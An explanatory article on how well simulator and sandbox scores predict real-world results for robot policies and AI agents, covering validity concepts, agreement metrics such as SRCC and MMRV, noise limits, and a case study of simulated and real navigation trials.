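# How well simulator and sandbox scores predict real-world results for robots and AI agents

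## What does it mean for a simulator to predict real results?

Engineers test many robots and AI agents in artificial environments before letting them act in real ones. A robot arm that will clear tables first clears simulated tables, and a software agent that will issue refunds first issues them to simulated customers in a copy of the shop's systems. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and mistakes in them do no damage. But the scores only measure performance in the artificial environment, while the people who read them want to know how the robot or agent will perform in the real one. Researchers can find out whether the scores predict real results only by comparing the two, and they have done this far more often for robots than for software agents.

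*YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026), a study of two-armed robots, describes choosing which of two candidates to deploy as a practical use of simulation. Suppose a team has two control programs for the same robot arm, A and B, where B is A after further training. The team can install only one and has only simulation results to compare them. A completed the task in 60% of its simulated attempts and B in 90%. B looks better, but how good a choice it is depends on the simulator's track record, which the two percentages don't show. A company faces the same problem if it has two mechanisms for stopping its refund agent from paying out money wrongly and has tried both only on a copy of its systems.

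In robotics, a policy is the program, usually a trained model, that chooses the next action. The term also covers software agents. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a policy. A simulator is software that imitates a robot's body and surroundings. The equivalent for software agents is a sandbox, an isolated copy or imitation of the software, services and users that the agent would deal with. A live service is a working website, account or programming interface whose changes affect real people or records. A safeguard is a mechanism meant to prevent or undo harmful agent actions, such as a classifier that flags suspicious requests, an approval step before a payment, or a rollback that restores the earlier state.

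### Resemblance is not prediction

A test's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast the real result that the test stands for. This is different from a simulator's fidelity, which is how closely the simulator resembles reality. Fidelity is the natural way to judge a simulator, and it includes whether surfaces look right and whether a simulated cup weighs as much as a real one.

The second term comes from psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe the procedure. An investigator gives people a test, independently measures what he wants to predict (the criterion) in the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. The study tests predictive validity if he measures the criterion some time after the test, and concurrent validity if he measures both at about the same time. Under this strict usage, a robotics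 lab that runs its simulated and real trials in the same month has measured concurrent validity. It has not yet tested whether the simulator's scores predict performance on a factory floor a year later.

Cronbach and Meehl use a block-manipulation test as an example of a predictive test. An employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score may predict something the employer does care about, so the test need not resemble the job. They distinguish predictive validity from content validity, where the tester shows that the test items are a fair sample of the activity in question. A developer who defends a simulator by pointing to its photorealistic kitchens is arguing for content validity. The argument may be sound, but it cannot show that the scores predict anything because it does not compare them with a criterion, such as real-world performance.

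Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) applied the distinction to robot simulators in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, a study of a navigating robot. They proposed judging a simulator primarily by whether the method that performs best in simulation also performs best in reality.

A simulator's visual realism doesn't determine how well it predicts which policy will do better on a real robot. Suppose two policies differ mainly in how often they reach for the wrong object. A simulator that draws mugs as grey cylinders and plates as grey discs may still reveal that difference. If the policies instead differ in how firmly they grip, a realistic-looking simulated kitchen in which nothing ever slips out of a gripper will overstate how well the policy with the weaker grip performs, and may rank it first.

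Nishizawa and colleagues tested whether image quality predicts which simulated scenes can be trusted. They reconstructed three robot workspaces from camera footage and ran three tasks in each, with two candidate policies per task, for nine comparisons in all. The policies were vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The researchers then degraded the reconstructions, by cutting holes in the background or by rebuilding it from fewer images, and used image-quality scores to predict where the simulation would still rank the two policies in the same order as the real world. Five ways of scoring produced between 28 and 32 correct predictions out of 45, while assuming that every scene is reliable gives 35, so nobody could have used the scores to throw out the bad scenes. The test was hard on the scores, because for one task all the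 mismatches came from a single workspace, and a cut-off chosen using the other two was therefore based on no failures.

Fidelity still matters to some degree. In the same experiments, rebuilding the scenes from a narrower camera view with a random 30% of the frames missing cut agreement on the order from eight of nine comparisons to six. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which compares three simulators against a real robot arm, goes further and concludes that fidelity is the main factor in how well simulated results track real ones. The evidence is rather indirect. Replacing the banana in one simulated task with five other objects changed the policies' success rates but not their order. This counts against one rival explanation, that the simulators differ because their objects differ, but it covers only one task and does not test the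 effect of changing fidelity itself.

High fidelity also takes effort. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that setting up a physics simulation takes a long time when both the looks and the dynamics must match reality. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) questions whether to pursue fidelity at all, arguing that even minor remaining differences can make it hard to turn a rising simulated score into a real improvement. Its alternative is a set of simple single-task simulations with many automatically generated scenes, which are hard to overfit. Fidelity seems worth the effort in the respects that separate the policies being compared, but it is hard to know which those are before running a real robot.

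### Four claims that a score may support

"B scored 90% in simulation" can serve as evidence for quite different statements about reality. Suppose the team eventually learns the true long-run success rates of its two policies on the real arm (the numbers are invented):

| | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% | 20% |
| Policy B (A after further training) | 90% | 25% |
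| Gain from the further training | 30 points | 5 points |

A claim about level concerns how often a policy will succeed in reality. Here the simulated level is badly wrong. The robot fails three times in four in reality, whereas one that succeeds nine times in ten might need only occasional supervision.

A claim about order concerns which policy is better. Here the simulation ranked the two policies correctly, so a team that only had to choose between them picked the better one.

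A claim about effect says how much difference a change makes. Further training produced a gain of 30 points in simulation but only 5 in reality. If that training took two months of data collection, the team got a sixth of the improvement it expected from that work. For safeguards, the claim about effect is usually the one that matters most. The safeguard effect is the difference in harm between otherwise equal runs with the safeguard off and on. A company may know that an approval step works better than a classifier without knowing whether either prevents enough harm to justify the delay.

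A simulator may also predict the wrong kind of failure. B might reach past the cup in simulation but drop it in the real world. The table would look the same whether or not the kinds of failure matched, but an engineer who used the simulated failures to fix B would start by working on the wrong problem.

If simulated success rates were exactly right for every policy, the order of the policies and the differences between them would also be right. In practice the rates are only roughly right, so a simulator can get one of these right and another wrong. Suppose two policies have real success rates of 50% and 52% but simulated rates of 52% and 50%. Each simulated rate is within two points of the real one, but the order is wrong. If simulation instead overstates both rates by 20 points, the difference between them is exactly right even though both rates are wrong. Even an accurate success rate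 is not enough to predict how a policy will fail.

The nine comparisons by Nishizawa and colleagues show with real data that a simulator can order policies correctly and still misjudge their success rates. With undamaged reconstructions, simulation put the two policies in the real order in eight cases, but the success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. The authors therefore claim agreement only on order, not on absolute success rates. The count of eight is itself uncertain because some of the differences were small. In the one reversal, the policies succeeded in 8 and 7 of 20 real rollouts, against 30 and 59 of 80 in simulation. The simulated order may have been wrong, or 20 real rollouts may have been too few to reveal the true order. In one of the eight agreements, the policies differed by only one success in simulation, 15 against 14.

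Their simulator also makes objects stick to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch them, to avoid an artificial slow slippage in the physics software. Real objects slip when the grip is poor. The authors acknowledge that the rule suppresses such failures, so scores from this simulator may help a team choose a policy but can't be used to predict dropped cups.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* shows a milder form of the problem. It measured how much different changes to a task hurt each policy, on a scale from 0 (least damaging) to 1 (most damaging). On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most damage (1.00 on average), followed by rearranged layouts (0.68). In VLA-Arena, one of the three simulators, layouts scored 1.00 and unfamiliar objects 0.30. A developer who used those simulated results to plan the next round of data collection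 would have prioritized new layouts, even though unfamiliar objects hurt the policies more on the real robot.

### Running the same policies in both places

Engineers use simulators both to train robot policies and to test them. In training, a policy learns in simulation, and engineers then move it to a robot and see how well it does. In testing, the policy is already finished, and engineers use its simulated score to estimate how it will do on a real robot. A simulator can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. For example, a simulator that varies friction and lighting widely may help a policy learn to handle many conditions, but give a poor estimate of how it will do in one ordinary, well-lit room.

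Researchers often take a policy trained on real data and test it in a simulator built from a real scene, an approach known as real-to-sim. *PolaRiS* (2025), which builds its scenes from scans, aims for simulated environments in which the ranking and relative performance of policies closely approximate their real behaviour. Because the simulator is unfamiliar to such a policy, a low score may mean that the policy is bad, or only that it handles rendered images poorly. A policy trained in the simulator could instead score too high if it learned behaviours that work only there.

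Paired evaluation is the basic way to test how well simulated scores predict real ones. Experimenters run the same policies on matched tasks in simulation and in reality, keeping the starting positions, time limits and rules for success as close as they can. Each policy then has a simulated score and a real one. Testing a single policy can show that the simulator scores it too high or too low. Checking whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, or predicts the size of the difference between them, requires at least two policies, and calculating a correlation requires more.

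*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used this design on a simulator that is itself a learned model. The researchers trained four types of policy on real data and tested finished and half-trained versions on four tasks, using the same 20 starting configurations per task in the simulator and the real world. Simulated and real performance correlated strongly, though scores were slightly higher in the simulator. The starting configurations came from the range on which the simulator had been trained, so the result doesn't show whether the correlation holds for unusual starts.

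Real-world results need as much scrutiny as simulated ones. According to the 2014 edition of the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the credibility of a study that checks how well scores predict an outcome depends on the quality of the criterion measure, which here is the real-world result. Twenty rollouts on a laboratory bench are a small sample, and the bench is a stand-in for the kitchen or warehouse where the robot will work.

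Pairing is harder for software agents. A live service may change between runs, and nobody can take back a real refund to repeat the trial. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, recommend fixed or replayable environments for comparing models, because changes in search results and tool responses could otherwise be confused with differences between the models. They compare the results to wind tunnel measurements, which are sound for the conditions in the tunnel but guarantee nothing about untested conditions.

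### Valid for what?

The American Educational Research Association defines the validity of examinations as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. It calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. The same objection applies when people call a simulator "validated" without specifying the interpretation and use, as they readily do.

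In VLA-Arena, the same simulator predicted the real ranking of the same five policies under one type of change but not under another. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the simulated ranking matched the real one exactly. When they altered the lighting and image sharpness, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones) was exactly zero. The policy that did best on the real robot came fourth in simulation, and the one that did worst came second. Neither result is precise, because there were only five policies and five real rollouts for each combination of policy, task and type of change. Still, a general verdict on the simulator would have been misleading for at least one type of change.

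Predictive validity also depends on the range of policies compared. Simulator scores may easily separate a policy that almost never works from one that almost always does, but be useless for choosing between two good ones. A useful statement of predictive validity therefore specifies which policies, tasks and conditions the paired trials covered, what counted as the real result, and which of the claims the trials supported.

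The team with policies A and B needs a record of that kind for policies like its own. If B costs nothing extra to install, evidence that the simulator ranks policies correctly is enough. If B needs a new camera on every robot arm, the team also needs to know how large the real gain will be, and a simulator that has always ranked policies correctly may still not predict that.

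## How is agreement between simulated and real scores calculated?

A paired evaluation produces a short table with one row per policy, giving its success rate in simulation and in reality. Researchers usually reduce the table to one or two numbers, and they have several to choose from, which test different claims. Write $R_i$ for the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ for its simulated rate and $N$ for the number of policies. Suppose a lab has tested four policies on a real robot and in two simulators (the numbers are invented):

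| | Real | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Policy 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Policy 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Policy 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each simulator puts one pair of policies in the wrong order, an error called a rank inversion. Simulator A swaps policies 2 and 3, which are almost equally good in reality. Simulator B swaps policies 1 and 2, so a team that relied on it would install a policy that works 60% of the time instead of one that works 80% of the time.

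### Correlation and order

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation. Kadian and colleagues, who used it to judge a simulator for a navigating robot, named it the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC):

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

Here $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ are the average simulated and real rates. When the policies are plotted, $r$ is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising straight line, near 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. It is 0.96 for simulator A and 0.75 for simulator B. Subtracting 20 points from every simulated score, or halving every simulated score, does not change $r$, so a high value doesn't show that simulated scores are close to real ones. It doesn't guarantee the right order either, since simulator A ranks a pair of policies in the wrong order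 despite its $r$ of 0.96.

The Spearman rank correlation, $\rho$, tests order alone. It is the Pearson correlation of the policies' ranks, and when there are no ties it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's simulated and real rank. In both simulators two policies are one rank out, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.80$ for both. Spearman therefore cannot separate simulator A's harmless mistake from simulator B's expensive one.

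Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed the Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV) for this reason, while validating simulators of robot arms. For every pair of policies, the rank violation is the difference between their real success rates if simulation puts them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. MMRV takes the worst violation for each policy and averages over the policies:

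$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when the two orders disagree. For simulator A, policies 2 and 3 each have a worst violation of 0.05 and the others have none, which gives 0.10/4 = 0.025. For simulator B, policies 1 and 2 each have a worst violation of 0.20, which gives 0.40/4 = 0.10, a worse result because lower values are better.

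The two measures of order can favour different simulators on real data too. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared three simulators, including SIMPLER, which Li and colleagues built, and REALM. Under changed lighting and image sharpness, SIMPLER had the better Spearman correlation (0.70 against 0.60) but more than twice REALM's MMRV (0.102 against 0.046). REALM's ranking had more mistakes, but they were between policies with closer real scores. On these numbers, REALM is probably the better simulator for choosing a policy.

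An MMRV means little without the range of the real success rates, because it cannot exceed that range. If all the policies' real success rates are within 5 percentage points of each other, MMRV is at most 0.05, even for a simulator that reverses the whole order. In the four-policy example, a simulator that gave every policy the same score would get an MMRV of 0.26, and one that completely reversed the order would get 0.49.

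### Level, effect and kind of failure

Claims about level need measures that compare the rates directly. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between simulated and real rates. The signed bias, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of a simulator for surgical robots, calls mean bias error, keeps the direction of each gap:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |S_i - R_i| \qquad\qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (S_i - R_i)$$

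Simulator B underrates policy 1 by 25 points, but its bias is only −2.5 points because its errors in opposite directions nearly cancel. Its MAE of 12.5 points shows that its rates are inaccurate, but not whether they are too high or too low, so it makes sense to report both bias and MAE.

A consistent bias is much easier to allow for than errors that go in both directions. *DREAM* (2026) tested three policies on two tasks in a reconstructed scene. Simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in five of the six cases and equal to it in the sixth, so an engineer could treat those scores as a little low and still use them. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) lists the signed gap for each robot and task. One robot's simulated score was 10 points too low for sorting fruit and 5 points too high for packing in a supermarket, so no single correction would fix both.

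None of these summaries reports the error in an effect, which is the error in the difference between two policies:

$$(S_i - S_j) - (R_i - R_j) = (S_i - R_i) - (S_j - R_j)$$

If a simulator's scores for two policies are off by the same amount in the same direction, the difference between them is still correct, as with policies 1 and 2 in simulator A. But simulator A scores policy 1 too low and policy 4 too high, which shrinks the difference between them from 60 points to 40.

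Pearson correlation comes closest to testing effects, because $r$ is high when simulated differences are roughly proportional to real ones. But $r$ does not depend on the ratio of real to simulated differences. In the earlier example, further training gained 30 points in simulation and 5 in reality, yet $r = 1$, because $r$ is always 1 when there are only two policies and simulation ranks them correctly. The slope of a straight line fitted to predict real scores from simulated ones estimates the ratio, which is one sixth in that example.

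Measures of order can also stay the same when the difference between policies shrinks sharply. Nishizawa and colleagues tested two policies for placing a pen in a box, with 80 simulated attempts each. In one reconstructed scene, the policies succeeded 25 times and 1 time. After the researchers cut a large hole in the scene's ceiling, they succeeded 7 and 4 times. The same policy still ranked first, but its lead fell from 30 percentage points to under 4.

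| Measure | Simulator A | Simulator B | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation (SRCC) | 0.96 | 0.75 | Effect, but only up to an unknown scale factor |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 | Order |
| MMRV | 0.025 | 0.10 | Order, weighted by the real cost of each mistake |
| Mean absolute error | 0.083 | 0.125 | Level |
| Signed bias | −0.018 | −0.025 | Level, on average over the policies |

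Success rates alone are not enough to check the remaining claim, which is about the kind of failure. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) records the stage at which each attempt stopped, then computes the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions. To get this distance, take the absolute difference between the simulated and real shares of attempts that stopped at each stage, add up the differences, and halve the sum. If half of all attempts succeed both in simulation and in reality, but every simulated failure is a missed reach and every real failure is a dropped cup, the distance is 0.5.

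### What distorts a correlation

A correlation depends on which policies the lab includes. Without policy 4, the weak one, simulator B's correlation falls from 0.75 to −0.09, while simulator A's falls only from 0.96 to 0.83. Nearly all of simulator B's correlation came from giving policy 4 a low score. Labs that need more data points often add half-trained versions of their policies, as *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* did, and these can also raise the correlation by widening the range of scores.

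Li and colleagues point out that when policies are all about equally good, $r$ may change drastically with small differences in real performance, which are often just noise. A developer choosing between two final candidates can face this problem.

A similar loss of range occurs when only one set of scores, simulated or real, is near the maximum. In the navigation study by Kadian and colleagues, all but one of nine models succeeded in almost every simulated attempt under the original settings, while their real success rates varied widely. The simulated success rates left almost no room for differences between models, and the SRCC was 0.18. For the same runs, the SRCC was 0.60 on a score that also rewarded short routes, which separated the models more. Harder simulated tasks, or a score that gives partial credit, can restore some of the lost range.

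Pooling scores across tasks is the distortion most likely to mislead readers, because it makes the sample look larger and the correlation stronger. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 90%, 85% and 80% on an easy task and 20%, 15% and 10% on a hard one. A simulator ranks them in reverse on both tasks, scoring them 80%, 85% and 90% on the easy task and 10%, 15% and 20% on the hard one. The correlation is −1 within each task but 0.97 over all six points, because both simulated and real scores are much lower on the hard task.

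*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of teaching robots from videos of people, using four tasks. Its headline correlation of 0.894 is calculated across all 16 combinations of method and task. The tasks were pooled because rank statistics are unstable with only four methods per task, which is a fair reason. But some of the correlation must come from the large differences in difficulty between tasks. In simulation, the best method succeeded 82% of the time at putting a mug on a plate and 35% of the time at fitting a ring onto a peg.

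They computed MMRV for each task and then averaged the results. It was zero for the mug and 0.171 for stacking bowls, the task with the worst ranking errors. When they left out stacking, average MMRV improved from 0.060 to 0.023, but the pooled correlation fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.887. The pooled correlation is therefore not a useful guide for choosing a method for stacking bowls.

*WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 over points that mix four policies with several levels of unfamiliarity in the scene, so it has the same ambiguity. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) instead calculated separate correlations for picking up, opening and closing things. It found 0.96 for picking up, with real results from 752 tasks. The correlations for opening and closing were also positive, but had larger error bars because there were fewer real attempts. Having separate correlations lets a user see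 which one to rely on.

Studies also differ in what each data point in the calculation represents. In Xiao and colleagues' study, each point pairs two policies trained with the same method, one for the simulator and one for the real robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, which combines a few real trials with many simulated ones, reports a correlation of 0.59 across individual paired trials. That figure is not directly comparable with a correlation across policies.

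### How much correlation noise removes

Real success rates are estimated from a limited number of rollouts. If a policy's true success probability is $p$, the standard error over $n$ rollouts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 30 rollouts and a 50% success probability, that is $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 9 percentage points. In the study by Nishizawa and colleagues, one policy succeeded in 8 of 20 real rollouts, which gives a 95% interval of 22% to 61% by the Wilson method they used.

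This noise lowers the correlation even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose each simulated score equals the policy's true real rate $T_i$, and the lab measures $R_i = T_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is sampling noise unrelated to $T_i$. Write $\sigma_T$ for the standard deviation of the true rates between policies and $\sigma_e$ for that of the noise. The covariance of simulated and measured scores is $\sigma_T^2$, because the noise contributes nothing to it. The standard deviation of the measured scores is $\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2}$. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

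$$r = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2}} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is 9.1 points, this comes to $10/\sqrt{100+83} = 0.74$. That is the value that $r$ would approach over many policies, and with only a handful it will scatter widely around it. The ceiling moves a good deal with the spread of the policies and the number of real rollouts (again taking success rates near 50%):

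| Spread of true rates (standard deviation) | 10 real rollouts each | 30 real rollouts each | 100 real rollouts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 10 points | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 25 points | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A study that finds 0.74 under the conditions in the middle of the table therefore has no evidence that its simulator is inaccurate. If the lab also ran only 30 simulated rollouts per policy, the same factor would apply a second time, and the highest value it could expect would be about 0.55.

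Noise in simulated scores is easy to reduce by running more trials. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) first used the same starting positions in simulation and reality, which limited the number of trials and left wide confidence intervals. It then used 200 random starts in simulation, which made the correlation estimates more stable. However, the simulated starts matched the real ones less closely, and the noise in the real results did not change. *RoboWorld* (2026), which compares a learned simulator with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies, found that the correlation rose with the number of trials, as the formula predicts.

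Dividing an observed correlation by the factor above estimates what the correlation would have been without noise. With few policies, the true spread is hard to estimate, and the corrected value can exceed 1, so running more real rollouts is better where possible.

Noise also affects the other measures. A perfect simulator checked against 30 real rollouts per policy at around 50% success would show a mean absolute error of about 7 points, and its MMRV would rise above zero whenever chance reversed the ranking of two close policies. Noise affects signed bias least, because independent errors tend to average out.

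### How uncertain a correlation from few policies is

Real trials are expensive, so most of these correlations rest on fewer than ten policies. The usual way to put an interval around $r$ is Fisher's transformation, which converts it to a quantity with an approximately normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-3}}$$

After changing the simulator's settings, Kadian and colleagues obtained an SRCC of 0.844 for success over their nine models. That gives $z = 1.235$ with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{6} = 0.408$. The 95% range for $z$ extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 0.435 to 2.035, which converts back to a correlation between about 0.41 and 0.97. The simulator could therefore be anything from modestly useful to excellent. Thirty models with the same correlation would have narrowed the range to between 0.70 and 0.92.

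Even the wide interval is somewhat too favorable to the simulator. The researchers picked the settings that gave the highest correlation on those same nine models, and Fisher's formula doesn't correct for this. The formula also assumes independent policies and roughly normal scores, but several checkpoints from one training run are similar, so they add less information than the same number of independent policies would.

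Very high correlations give narrower intervals. *RoboWorld*'s correlation of 0.989 over eight policies has an interval of roughly 0.94 to 0.998. The formula doesn't work with three policies, because $N-3$ is zero. *DREAM* compares three policies and reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on its two tasks, with an MMRV of zero on both. These results are encouraging but weak evidence of agreement, because three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores would produce a correlation of 0.98 or more about one time in sixteen, and a random ordering of three policies is right one time in six.

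Comparing two simulators calls for an interval on the difference between their correlations with real scores. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute when both are compared with the same real results, because a lucky or unlucky real score affects both correlations. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* calculates the interval by resampling. It repeatedly draws ten of its test conditions, recalculates $r$ for both reconstructions on the same draw, and records the difference. The interval is the middle 95% of those differences.

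The same study counts a test condition as consistent with reality if the interval for the difference between its simulated and real averages includes zero. This standard is lenient with only twenty attempts on each side. For a task scored as success or failure, with success rates near 50%, the interval would extend about 31 points either way, so a simulator that was wrong by 20 points would usually pass. A lab that wants to claim its simulated scores are at the right level should set a tolerance in advance, say 10 points, and show that the whole interval lies within it.

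### What a validation report should state

The most useful thing a lab can publish is the table of successes and attempts for every policy, task and condition, in simulation and in reality. A reader can calculate any of the measures from it, including ones that the lab did not choose. Around that table, a validation report should state:

- which claim the simulator is meant to support (level, order, effect or kind of failure), and what result would have counted against it;
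- what one data point stands for, how the lab chose the policies, and which of them are versions of the same one;
- the range of real success rates, and whether the simulated scores crowd near 0% or 100%;
- results for each task separately, with any pooled figure alongside them;
- a measure of order together with MAE and signed bias, and the simulated and real differences for any pair of policies that someone must choose between;
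- an interval for each measure, the method behind it, and the correlation that a perfect simulator could have reached with that many real rollouts;
- how far the result moves when the lab leaves out one policy or one task;
- whether anyone adjusted the simulator using the same real results that the report now uses to validate it.

In the four-policy example, anyone writing such a report on simulator B would have to disclose that its correlation of 0.75 disappears when policy 4 is removed, and that the simulator ranks the best policy second.

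## What did paired tests on a navigating robot find?

Kadian and colleagues introduced the SRCC in a study of a simple task. A robot starts in a room it has never seen, receives the position of a goal relative to its own, and has to drive there without a map. In 2019, teams competed at this task in the Habitat Challenge, which ran entirely in a simulator called Habitat. Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether policies that did better in such a contest would also do better on a real robot.

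### The room and its copy

The researchers arranged tall cardboard boxes into an easy, a medium and a hard layout in a laboratory room of 6.5 by 10 metres. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. In each layout, a small wheeled robot called a LoCoBot drove five routes, which linked five waypoints in a loop. The simulated robot drove the same routes from the same starting positions and headings. A run succeeded if the policy issued a stop command within 20 cm of the goal.

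The researchers trained nine policies by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. Three used a depth camera, three used a colour camera, and three estimated depth from colour images. Some of the training simulators let the robot slide along walls, and some added random errors to its movements, known as actuation noise. Each policy drove each of the 15 routes three times in simulation and three times in the real world, for 810 rollouts in total. The 405 real rollouts took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours on the robot.

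Under the challenge settings (apart from changes such as the robot's size and turning angle, which they matched to the LoCoBot), the SRCC was 0.18 for success. For success weighted by path length (SPL) it was 0.603. A failed rollout has an SPL of 0, and a successful one has the length of the shortest route divided by the distance travelled. Ranking the policies by SPL put 9 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. The table gives the average SPL of each policy, including the scores after the researchers had retuned the simulator:

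| Vision | Training simulator | Real robot | Challenge settings | Retuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | Half noise, no sliding | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth camera | Full noise, no sliding | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth camera | No noise, sliding | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | Half noise, no sliding | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | Full noise, no sliding | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
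| Estimated depth | No noise, sliding | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour camera | Half noise, no sliding | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour camera | Full noise, no sliding | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour camera | No noise, sliding | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

### Sliding along walls

The researchers traced much of the mismatch to Habitat letting the robot slide along obstacles instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games do this because it makes steering easier for a person.

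When the simulated robot is touching a wall at an angle and the policy chooses to move forward, Habitat slides the robot along the wall, perhaps far enough to get round a corner. It then records the distance travelled as a straight line between the robot's positions before and after the action, even if that line cuts through the wall. A series of such moves can produce a recorded path shorter than any route a robot could actually drive. Training rewarded efficient paths, so the policies learned to use these shortcuts. They don't work on the LoCoBot, because its bump sensors force it to stop when it touches an obstacle.

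Sliding also raised the scores of policies that had never trained with it. When the researchers turned it off, average SPL in the simulated room fell by 0.20 for the three policies trained with sliding and by 0.13 for the other six. A lenient collision rule helps any policy that bumps into things, even one that hasn't learned to exploit collisions.

Kadian and colleagues write that policies exploiting the sliding rule "fail disastrously in the real world", but their averages don't show this. The three policies trained with sliding had a mean real-world SPL of 0.61, against 0.55 for the other six. The groups also differed in training noise, so the comparison doesn't show that sliding was harmless. There is good evidence that sliding made simulated scores misleading, but much weaker evidence that it made the policies worse on the robot.

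### Choosing the settings that predict best

The researchers then searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest SRCC. They kept the same policies and real results, and reran the simulated rollouts with sliding on or off and with eleven levels of actuation noise. The best combination had no sliding and no noise, and differed from the challenge settings only in having sliding off. Turning sliding off raised the SRCC from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL, and cut the rank inversions from nine to five.

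The remaining inversions were also smaller. Under the challenge settings, the simulator ranked one policy below another that was 0.20 worse in reality. After retuning, no inverted pair differed by more than 0.09. The mean absolute error in SPL fell from 0.14 to 0.05. But retuning would have done little for a team that only wanted the best policy, since the depth-camera policy trained with full noise ranked first under both settings. Its lead in simulation grew from 0.01 to 0.06.

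Zero noise predicted best, which is surprising because real robots never move exactly as commanded. The simulated noise was a random displacement for each type of action, which the makers of the robot's control software had derived from motion-capture measurements of the robot. Kadian and colleagues suggest that this noise model may not match reality. If the real errors were smaller, or consistently to one side rather than random, the added noise would have disturbed the simulated robot in ways the real one didn't experience. Another possible reason is that a policy sees its new position after every action and can correct small errors before they matter. Zero noise may also have come out best partly by chance, because the test used only nine policies, which makes similar noise levels hard to distinguish.

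The result is not evidence against adding noise during training. For each kind of vision, the policy trained with full noise did better on the real robot than the one trained with half noise, by 0.11 to 0.15. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) measured the movement errors of their own robot, a four-legged Spot, and added them during training. Their policies reached every goal with or without this noise, but path efficiency on the robot rose from 83% without it to as much as 89% with it.

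### Did the retuning work, or fit the nine policies?

Kadian and colleagues chose the settings and measured the improvement using the same nine policies in the same room, so some of the gain may come from overfitting to those results. No single policy explains the gain. Leaving out each policy in turn gives an SPL correlation between 0.47 and 0.79 under the challenge settings, and between 0.83 and 0.91 after retuning. But this isn't a held-out check, because every policy had already influenced the choice of settings.

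The case for turning sliding off is stronger than the case for leaving the noise at zero. The LoCoBot stops on contact, which is a reason to turn sliding off regardless of the correlations. Zero noise has no similar justification and contradicts what engineers know about robots, so that setting could easily fail to carry over to another robot or room.

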